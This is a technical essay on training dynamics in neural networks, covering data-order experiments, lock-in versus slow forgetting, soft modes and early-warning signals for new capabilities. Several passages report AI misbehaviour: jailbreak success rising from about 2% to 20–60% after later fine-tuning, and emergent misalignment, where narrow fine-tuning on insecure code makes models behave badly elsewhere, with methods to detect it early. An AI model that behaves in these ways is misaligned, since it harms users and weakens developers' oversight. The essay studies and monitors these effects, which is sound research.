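Mao and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, tracked the predictions of image classifiers during training. For 50,000 images and ten classes, a network's predictions consist of 450,000 independent numbers, since the ten probabilities for each image must add up to one. Networks with different architectures, sizes, optimisers and starting weights stayed close to the same manifold, a surface with only a few dimensions within this 450,000-dimensional space.

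This is strong evidence that learning is more regular than the number of weights suggests. But all these networks were learning the same correct answers on the same images, so a difference between networks that affected only a few of those images, or only new kinds of image, would barely show on such a surface. The 100 BERT models were also nearly indistinguishable on their standard test.

Networks can also learn the same features but store them differently. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily on the same data. They produced the two kinds by changing the scale of the starting weights. Both kinds classified simulated magnets as ordered or disordered by computing each magnet's energy, and both did addition modulo 113 using sine and cosine waves.

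To compare the encodings, the researchers removed the smallest weights in each layer and measured how accuracy fell. Their compressibility score is 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the average accuracy over all fractions removed, from none to all. A network that stays perfectly accurate until half its weights are gone and then gets everything wrong scores 2, and one that stays perfectly accurate until 90% are gone scores 10. For modular addition, some steadily trained networks were about five times as compressible as those that grokked. With stronger weight decay, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%.

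The difference disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and the magnet task showed no clear relation between starting scale and compressibility. So the route to a solution can affect its encoding, but does not always. A related conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings*, reports that both routes also lead to the same features on handwritten digits. These experiments varied the starting weights rather than the data, so they do not test the effect of early examples.

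### How to run an order experiment

A cleaner test gives every model the same data and changes only when each part arrives:

1. Choose a block of special data and a larger body of ordinary data, and fix the number of times each example appears.
2. Place the block early in some runs and late in others, using the same starting weights for each pair of runs.
3. Repeat with several seeds, and include pairs that have the same overall order but different random shuffles.
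4. Give all the models an identical final phase of training.
5. Test them on new kinds of input as well as ordinary test questions.
6. Keep training and measure how quickly any difference disappears.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, followed much of this procedure with small image classifiers. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet they gave different answers to about 3% of the test images.

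Five pairs of networks trained together for 50,000 steps. Their average error rates were 1.52% and 1.68%, but they disagreed on 2.93% of images. These figures imply that both networks in a pair were wrong on only 0.14–0.27% of images, so most of their mistakes were different. Their internal signals also remained different. Mutlu trained new classifiers on these signals in the 20 main pairs. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, accuracy was practically equal for the two histories, so both networks still contained the information about the digits, but arranged differently.

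The experiment lacks the same-order pairs in step 3. Since image classifiers are so sensitive to small disturbances early in training, two networks that both learned 0–4 first might have differed just as much if their batches came in different random orders. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the order of the digits.

The number of seeds matters for a similar reason. When Lu and colleagues introduced safety text after 504 billion tokens instead of 49 billion, its protective effect was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across three paired seeds. The standard error is therefore 2.6, so the true effect could easily be zero. With the same variation, it would take roughly nine pairs to detect a 5-point effect about 80% of the time.

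Recency is harder to control for, because early data always has more training after it. One solution is to test each model after about the same amount of ordinary training since the special block. Suppose that, in a run of 100 billion tokens, one model is trained on the block at the start and another is trained on it after 50 billion tokens. Researchers can test the first model at 50 billion tokens and the second at 100 billion. If early data has a special role, the block should have a larger effect on the first model.

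**The learning rate** must also be the same during both exposures. It usually falls over a run, so a late example may move the weights only a tenth as far as an early one. This affects the comparison by Minder and colleagues, because the late reflections arrived as the learning rate was falling. A constant rate removes this difference, but the same step can still affect a new network and a well-trained one differently.

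### Telling lock-in from slow forgetting

A difference that survives for a long time may still be fading. Suppose that early data creates a 20-point gap between two models, and 1,000 steps of identical training reduce it to 16. If the gap keeps shrinking by 20% every 1,000 steps, it will be 12.8 points after 2,000 steps and about 2 after 10,000. But if 15 points are permanent and only the other 5 fade, the gap will be 15.2 points after 2,000 steps and 15 after 10,000. The gap is 16 points at 1,000 steps in both cases, so a single measurement at that point can't distinguish them.

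As in Pawlak's experiments, a low learning rate can make a temporary difference look permanent. At a tenth of the learning rate, 10,000 steps train the network roughly as much as 1,000 steps at the earlier rate, so even a gap that would eventually disappear would still be about 16 points. Researchers should therefore plot the gap against the number of steps times the learning rate, and restore the earlier rate before calling a difference permanent.

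Minder and colleagues ran a short version of this test by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse on the constitution and the moral dilemmas, but those with reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead. In every model, the success rate of direct jailbreak requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. This suggests that the values persisted better than the refusals, but one round of later training cannot show whether the lead was permanent.

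Even a permanent gap may not be lock-in, because the later data may not favour one model's solution over the other's. In Mutlu's experiment, the 50,000 shared steps were 128 passes through the same images, without weight decay. Once a network fits those images, further training does very little to move it towards its partner's solution, so the difference could last simply because both solutions fit the data.

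Testing for lock-in therefore requires later data that directly favours the alternative. If one model has learned to value honesty over loyalty and another the reverse, researchers could train both on many examples where honesty is correct, then test them on new dilemmas. They would need to increase the number and variety of examples until the gap between the two models closed or stopped shrinking. Training a new model on the same examples would test whether the data can teach a model to favour honesty. If the new model learned to do so but the model that first learned to value loyalty could not, even at a high learning rate, the early structure would be blocking later learning.

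## Soft modes and early warnings of a new capability

If a behaviour is hard to remove once it has formed, developers need to know that it is coming. A soft mode in a network would show when a capability was about to appear and which weights would change.

### Soft modes in crystals

William Cochran and Philip Anderson independently developed the theory of soft modes around 1960. The atoms in a crystal vibrate in shared patterns, or modes, and the frequency of each mode is proportional to the square root of its stiffness. In strontium titanate, each titanium atom sits in a cage of six oxygen atoms, and in one mode neighbouring cages rock in opposite directions. This rocking slows as the crystal cools, and below about 105 kelvin the cages stay tilted in that alternating pattern.

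In the simplest version of the theory, the stiffness is proportional to the distance from the transition temperature. The mode is therefore ten times slower at 1 kelvin above the transition than at 100 kelvin above it. The formula for a continuous transition, f = r m² + ½m⁴, has the same property, since its curvature at m = 0 is 2r, which falls steadily to zero as the transition approaches.

Soft-mode theory describes how one crystal structure changes into another. The freezing of a liquid is a first-order transition and does not require a soft mode. *crystals in nns technical companion piece* proposes crystallisation as a better template for learning than magnets or condensing vapour, but if learning resembles freezing, there is less reason to expect a soft mode before a new capability appears.

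### Recovery time and fluctuations

The curvature of a network's loss corresponds to stiffness. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them.

Suppose a network is near a minimum of the loss, displaced from it by x along a direction with curvature h. The loss rises by ½hx², so its slope is hx. One step of SGD with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds noise. The displacement therefore shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1/(ηh) steps.

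If the slope estimates have variance σ², each step adds η²σ² to the variance of x. The variance v stops changing when v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ². For small ηh, this gives v ≈ ησ²/(2h). With η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the values are:

| Curvature h | Recovery time in steps | Variance of x | Correlation between values 100 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
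| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Systems near a transition often recover more slowly from disturbances, which physicists call critical slowing down. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and autocorrelation rise in many systems as they approach a transition, and describes methods for finding the critical mode, the pattern that recovers most slowly. A soft mode in a crystal oscillates slowly because atoms have inertia. Since plain SGD has no inertia, a network displaced along a soft direction returns slowly to the minimum without oscillating.

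The average loss doesn't show any of this. Fluctuations along the direction add ½hv to the loss on average, which equals ησ²/4, or 0.0025 in every row of the table. The network wanders much farther along the soft direction, but the loss rises less steeply there. Researchers therefore have to measure the weights, the internal signals or the losses on individual examples instead.

Researchers can also measure recovery directly by making two copies of a network and pushing one a short way along the direction. If both copies then train on the same batches in the same order, subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels most of the noise. A push of 0.1 shrinks to 0.037 after 100 steps if h = 1, but only to 0.099 if h = 0.01.

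### Reading a coming change from the Hessian

The two-layer network from the section on transition orders has a true soft mode. The network multiplies its input by w₁w₂, the correct multiplier is 0.8, and β is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose a researcher starts with both weights at zero and slowly lowers β. The curvature is β/2 − 0.8 in the direction where the weights grow with the same sign, and β/2 + 0.8 in the direction where they grow with opposite signs.

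| β | Curvature, same sign | Curvature, opposite signs | Recovery time, same sign (η = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 500 steps |
| 1.7 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 2,000 steps |
| 1.62 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 10,000 steps |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.60 | No recovery |

A straight line through the first two curvatures in the same-sign column reaches zero at β = 1.6, where the network starts to learn. The weights then grow in the soft direction. This direction doesn't indicate whether both weights will become positive or both negative, because the two outcomes are equivalent.

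Ziyin and Ueda proved that the transition is first-order with three layers. In that case, the curvature at zero is β/3 in every direction, so no direction is softer than the others. The curvature is still 0.29 at β ≈ 0.88, where the learned state becomes the better one. The Hessian therefore can't be used to predict when the network will learn or which direction it will take.

The three-layer network can give a warning when β rises instead. In the learned state, the curvature along the direction in which all three weights shrink together falls from about 1.36 at β = 0.5 to 0.60 at 0.88 and 0.28 at 1.0, and reaches zero at about 1.05, where the learned state disappears. This warning is useful only if noise doesn't carry the network over the barrier first. The digit classifiers of Ersoy and colleagues, which lose the ability to recognise particular digits as weight decay rises, would be a good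 place to look for the same pattern in a nonlinear network.

In a larger network, the main difficulty is finding the right direction. Measuring the curvature along a known direction takes only three values of the loss, one at the current weights and one a small distance away on each side. But the Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries. Iterative methods can find the largest eigenvalues without writing out the whole matrix, but a soft direction is usually hard to pick out because many other directions also have eigenvalues near zero.

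*Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals* (2026) proposes tracking how the eigenvectors turn instead of changes in the eigenvalues, which it argues become detectable only close to a transition. This can't be a general rule for networks, because in the two-layer example the eigenvectors never turn and the soft eigenvalue falls linearly from the start.

In a convincing test, researchers would make the prediction in advance by choosing a softening direction and extrapolating its curvature to zero. Afterwards, they would compare that direction with the actual change in the weights. Two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001 in absolute value, so even a similarity of 0.1 would be far above chance.

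### What could soften a direction during an ordinary run?

In these examples the researcher changes the weight decay, just as a physicist changes the temperature. In most training runs, however, the loss function stays the same, so a network that had settled at a minimum would not soften. A direction can soften only if other weights are still moving and change the curvature along it.

This could happen when one part of a circuit depends on another, as an induction head depends on a head that marks each position with the previous token. Suppose the dependent part is a product of two weights, and weight decay with β/2 = 0.1 keeps both near zero. The pattern available to this part has strength s, which rises from zero by 0.00001 per step as the other part develops. The curvature along the growing direction is 0.1 − s, so it reaches zero after 10,000 steps.

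The fluctuations would not keep up with this change. At a learning rate of 0.01, the recovery time is 10,000 steps when only 1,000 steps remain before h reaches zero. Solving the equation for this run shows the variance rising only about 5.6 times by that point, whereas under the steady-state formula it would grow without limit. The capability would appear later still, because the weights would have to grow from these small fluctuations.

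Without weight decay, the two-layer network has no softening phase. The curvature along the direction in which its weights grow is −s at the start, so the network is at a saddle and already moving away. A researcher could still get a warning by tracking the growth of the weights, but that warning would not come from critical slowing down.

### How SGD can hide the signal

The variance formula assumes that σ² stays constant as h falls, but mini-batch noise is often weaker in directions of low curvature. If σ² is proportional to h, the two cancel and the variance of x doesn't change. Recovery still slows, so perturbing x and measuring how long it takes to return can reveal softening that doesn't show up in the variance.

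Short measurement windows cause a separate problem by hiding most of the rise in variance. In the example where h falls from 1 to 0.01, the full variance rises about 100-fold. Within a window of 100 steps, the average variance rises only from about 0.0013 to 0.0017, because the slow direction hardly moves in that time. Within a window of 10,000 steps, the average variance rises about 27-fold. But a long window also picks up other changes in the network, and the run may end before the slowest directions have settled.

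Lowering the learning rate also slows recovery at every curvature, so researchers have to compare recovery times in steps multiplied by the learning rate.

*Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) proves that a single measured quantity will show critical slowing down if three conditions hold. One mode must approach instability while staying separate from the faster modes, the measured quantity must respond to that mode, and the noise must disturb that mode. A large network could easily break the first condition, since it may have thousands of nearly flat directions at once.

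The measured quantity must also respond strongly enough to movement along the soft direction. Suppose a signal picks up only 2% of the displacement along that direction and has a constant variance of 0.005 from other sources. When the variance along the soft direction rises from 0.005 to 0.5, the signal's variance rises by only 4%. For similar reasons, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) cautions against taking the absence of a signal as evidence that a transition is far away.

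### Flat directions that don't foretell a change

Researchers call several kinds of low-curvature direction "soft". Only curvature that is falling towards zero indicates that the current state is about to become unstable. Other directions have low curvature because of a symmetry or because the data barely constrain them.

When a system has a continuous symmetry, such as rotation, it may have a ring of equally good states. After settling into one of them, the system can still move along the ring without raising its energy. Physicists call slow, gentle variations along such directions Goldstone modes. Exchanging two hidden units in a neural network is a discrete symmetry, so it produces separate minima instead of a continuous valley.

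Bamler and Mandt (2018), in *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, studied models that represent words or other items as vectors at successive time steps. Rotating all the vectors for one time step doesn't change how well they fit that step's data, but a penalty on differences between neighbouring steps favours a common orientation. In a test with 30 time steps, the vectors fitted each step's data after about 400 iterations of gradient descent, but their orientation still changed gradually from one step to the next. Removing this twist took many more iterations.

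For a penalty of strength c and T time steps, the smallest non-zero curvature is 2c(1 − cos(π/T)). This is about 0.011c for 30 time steps and 0.00011c for 300, so the longest twist takes about 100 times as long to disappear in the longer chain. Bamler and Mandt's algorithm handled the rotations separately and converged orders of magnitude faster. It also let their model match modern words to historical equivalents, such as "car" to "wagon", which the model could not do with ordinary optimisation. A symmetry direction can delay a useful ability, but its low curvature doesn't show when the ability will arrive, because the curvature in these models depends on the length of the chain and the strength of the penalty.

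Goldstone modes can also carry signals through the layers of a network. In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026) built networks whose internal layers have a rotational symmetry, so rotating the signals entering a layer rotates the signals leaving it by the same angle. The tasks do not have this symmetry. If the initial weights are too small, the signals shrink to zero, leaving nothing to rotate. Each layer multiplies the average squared size of small signals by σ_W², where σ_W is the scale of the initial weights. With σ_W = 0.95, about 0.004% remains after 100 layers.

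Above σ_W = 1, the signals keep a finite size, and the angle between two inputs passes through unchanged. Iqbal and colleagues trained 100-layer networks for five passes through clothing images. The symmetric networks began to learn at almost exactly σ_W = 1, while comparable networks without the symmetry trained poorly. This is a real connection between a phase transition and learning, but the transition depends on the starting weights. The flat direction is a permanent channel for information, so it doesn't indicate that a particular capability is about to form.

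Sloppy directions have low curvature because moving along them barely changes the network's outputs on the data. If a linear model has an input whose size is always about 0.01, the curvature for that input's weight is about 0.0001 throughout training. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight takes about a million steps to recover from a disturbance. In classifiers, a few large eigenvalues usually stand apart from a bulk of others. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* derives this pattern from neural collapse, in which examples of the same class come to produce nearly identical internal signals. The outputs' insensitivity to sloppy directions may also help explain why the predictions of different image classifiers stay near the same low-dimensional surface.

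The following checks help to separate the three:

| Direction | Curvature over time | Effect of moving along it |
|---|---|---|
| **True soft mode** | Falls towards zero | May lead to a new state with different outputs |
| **Symmetry direction** | Stays at zero, or near it if the symmetry is slightly broken | Leaves the outputs, or the fit to each part of the data, almost unchanged |
| **Sloppy direction** | Stays low | Changes the outputs very little on the available data |

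The last row depends on the data, because a direction that is sloppy on ordinary text could matter a great deal on a kind of text the researchers never tested.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The clearest soft modes in a learning system occur in restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn to generate examples like those in their training data. They have visible units, which represent the data, and hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same group don't connect to each other. The weights give each combination of unit values an energy E, and the machine generates that combination with probability proportional to exp(−E). Its temperature is therefore exactly 1, so the uncertainty about treating SGD noise as a temperature doesn't arise.

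Singular value decomposition splits the weights into pairs of patterns, one across the visible units and one across the hidden units, and the singular value w is the strength of each pair. In a simple large machine with units of ±1, a faint visible pattern of size m produces a hidden pattern of size wm, which in turn produces a visible pattern of size w²m. The pattern dies away if w is below 1 and sustains itself if w is above 1, in which case physicists say the mode has condensed.

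Fluctuations along the pattern are proportional to 1/(1 − w²), which is 5.3 at w = 0.9 and 50 at w = 0.99. The number of sampling rounds it takes for a disturbance to fade grows in the same way. So a researcher can pause training and, with the weights held fixed, generate samples from the machine to measure how close a mode is to condensing.

In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values during training, first in simplified machines they could analyse exactly and then in machines trained on real data. They found a series of transitions in which the machine learned the main patterns of the data one after another. They also compared data sets of increasing dimension, a finite-size test that many claims about neural networks lack. They concluded that the transitions were genuine, and that the first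 followed the same scaling laws as a magnet in which every atom interacts with every other.

This is good evidence that a network can acquire structure through continuous transitions preceded by soft modes. The evidence doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because a transformer has no comparable energy for its internal signals. A researcher would have to find a soft direction in the weights instead, and deal with the difficulties that SGD adds.

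### Watching the losses on individual examples

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) proposed a warning method that avoids computing the Hessian. They call its central object the two-datapoint reduced density matrix, a name adapted from quantum chemistry. It measures whether the losses on different examples rise and fall together:

1. Choose a fixed set of examples, called the probe set.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the loss on each example.
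3. Keep the most recent records in a sliding window.
4. Calculate the covariance between every pair of examples over the window.
5. Find the eigenvalues of this covariance matrix.
6. Track the variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns of change there are.

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose there are four examples, and the loss on each has a variance of 1. If the losses vary independently, all four eigenvalues are 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their variance is 2.43 and the participation ratio is 16/13.72, or about 1.17, so nearly all the change follows one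 shared pattern.

The reasoning is that a new capability affects many examples at once. If the network starts moving along a direction that affects all of them, their losses should change together before the capability works well enough to show up in a test. The method takes little compute, since it needs only the losses on the probe set and the eigenvalues of one matrix. For the first few steps of training, when there are too few records to fill a window, Hennick and Corlouer use a version that adds small random changes to the weights and compares the resulting losses.

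A soft mode can also be visible in the losses on individual examples when it is hard to see in the average loss. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for different examples cancel, but each slope can be nonzero. Suppose two examples have slopes of 1 and −1 along a soft direction, and the network trains on one of them at a time with a learning rate of 0.01. As the curvature falls from 1 to 0.01, the variance of each loss rises from about 0.005 to 0.5. One loss falls whenever the other rises, so the average hardly moves, but one eigenvalue of the losses' covariance matrix grows.

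The example also shows how the method could fail. If the slopes shrink to 0.1 and −0.1 as the curvature falls, the noise becomes 100 times weaker. The variance of x then stays at 0.005, and the variance of each loss falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, so the signal fades even though the direction has softened.

Hennick and Corlouer intend only the eigenvalue variance to serve as the warning, but they also use the order in which the two measures change. If the eigenvalue variance rises first, they infer that one direction is leading and others may follow. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions are loosening together before one pulls ahead.

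### Results and lead times

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They already knew when each transition occurred and checked when the eigenvalue variance rose. They reported that the variance gave an early warning in all four settings with almost no tuning. The method's practical value depends on how much earlier it gives a warning than a simpler measure does.

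**Deep linear networks** allow an exact comparison. Suppose the two-layer network has a correct multiplier of 1 and no weight decay or noise, and all the probe examples have inputs of the same size. Over a short window, the largest eigenvalue is then proportional to the square of the speed at which the loss is falling. It peaks when the loss falls fastest, which is 0.35 time units before the network is halfway to the correct answer, or about 350 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

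The rise towards the peak is an earlier warning. The eigenvalue variance passes 1% of its eventual peak about 1,450 steps before the halfway point, but by then the loss has fallen by 10%. A researcher following the run live would also not know how high the peak will be. In this simplest case, the method adds nothing to a careful look at the loss curve. It could add more in a network that learns several patterns, where improvements on some examples can offset declines on others.

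The formula in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* is a useful standard for judging early warnings of grokking. Its average error would be about 5,300 steps for a delay of 30,000. A warning only 1,000 steps ahead could still improve on the formula by narrowing down the time, but it would need to come before the test loss begins to improve, since researchers can measure that directly.

For induction heads, the benchmark is the roughly 975 steps of warning that Howe got from a known precursor head. Coming close would be impressive because the new method doesn't require knowing the circuit. The method would also need to work across many seeds. Howe's runs all learned within a range of 1,750 steps, so predicting the average time would already be fairly accurate.

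**Emergent misalignment** is where a warning would matter most to developers, since they could stop the fine-tuning before the behaviour spread. The choice of examples also matters most here, because a probe set made only of insecure code would measure how well the model was learning to write such code. To detect a wider change, the set would need ordinary questions, with losses measured on good or bad answers. A useful test would compare the eigenvalue variance with the simplest alternative, which is to ask the model such questions at every checkpoint and count the bad answers.

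### Missed warnings and false alarms

Hennick and Corlouer already knew about transitions in all four settings. They acknowledge that the probe set limits what the method can detect, and that this would be a larger problem for models trained on more varied data. If a new ability affected one text in 10,000, a random probe set of 1,000 texts would have about a 90% chance of containing none that it affects. Researchers can choose more relevant texts only for abilities they expect.

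The eigenvalue variance can also change for reasons unrelated to a new ability, because it depends on how strongly the losses fluctuate as well as on whether they move together. Halving the batch size roughly doubles every eigenvalue, which roughly quadruples the eigenvalue variance but leaves the participation ratio the same. A warning is therefore more convincing if the eigenvalue variance rises relative to the square of the average eigenvalue.

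The size of the window matters too. Ten records of the losses on 100 examples can produce at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. Even if the losses are independent and each has a measured variance of 1, the variance of the eigenvalues is at least 10. Researchers can get a fair baseline by shuffling the order of each example's records separately, which destroys any shared movement, and recalculating the eigenvalues. Comparing against this baseline doesn't remove the effect of ordinary progress, since losses that all fall steadily also move together.

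Slowing down can be a false alarm. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (2026) analyses how a changing system can show the usual warning signs without approaching a critical point. This can happen when disturbances are temporarily amplified, or when the way modes affect one another changes. A training run changes constantly, so such signals have many chances to arise.

Over a long run, a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. If it makes 1,000 separate checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and also detects three real transitions, it would raise about 13 alarms, of which only three would be correct. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers need runs in which the ability never appears. The measure of instability in *Feature Lottery?*, for example, gave the same early signal in runs that never generalised.

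An alarm also doesn't show whether the coming change is good or bad. The leading eigenvector can help, because it shows which examples are changing together. If most of them involve arithmetic, the network may be learning a rule for arithmetic. Researchers would still have to test that interpretation, for example by training copies of the network with and without those examples.

### First-order transitions

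In a first-order transition, the network's current state can stay stable until the network leaves it, so there can be little warning. In the formula f = r m² − 2m⁴ + m⁶, for example, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces the curvature at m = 0 from 2 to 1, so recovery takes only twice as long. The barrier falls from 0.148 to 0.034, and at a temperature of 0.01, the Arrhenius formula gives an expected wait before escape about 95,000 times shorter. A researcher could easily miss the doubling of the recovery time, and could not tell from it that escape had become so much more likely.

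*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) makes the same distinction between slower recovery and a greater risk of escape. In one pair of experimental settings, the recovery time of a warm state roughly doubled while its distance from the edge state, which separates it from the alternative state, was halved. The paper recommends combining several measures because they provide different information. For a network, this would mean measuring the curvature to track recovery and training many noisy copies to estimate the chance of escape.

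Hennick and Corlouer accept that critical slowing down need not precede a first-order transition. They still describe learning in deep linear networks as first-order, because the network has to find a narrow valley before it can move quickly along it. But these networks have no barrier to cross, so their learning is better described as slow escape from a saddle. The warning in these networks comes from growth that has already begun, so it is not evidence that the method can predict an escape over a barrier.

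If a capability does start with a rare nucleus, a monitor could at best detect the nucleus soon after it forms. The time to act would then be however long the nucleus takes to grow, regardless of how long training had run before it formed. A circuit that has no effect until its last part is in place may have no growth stage to detect.
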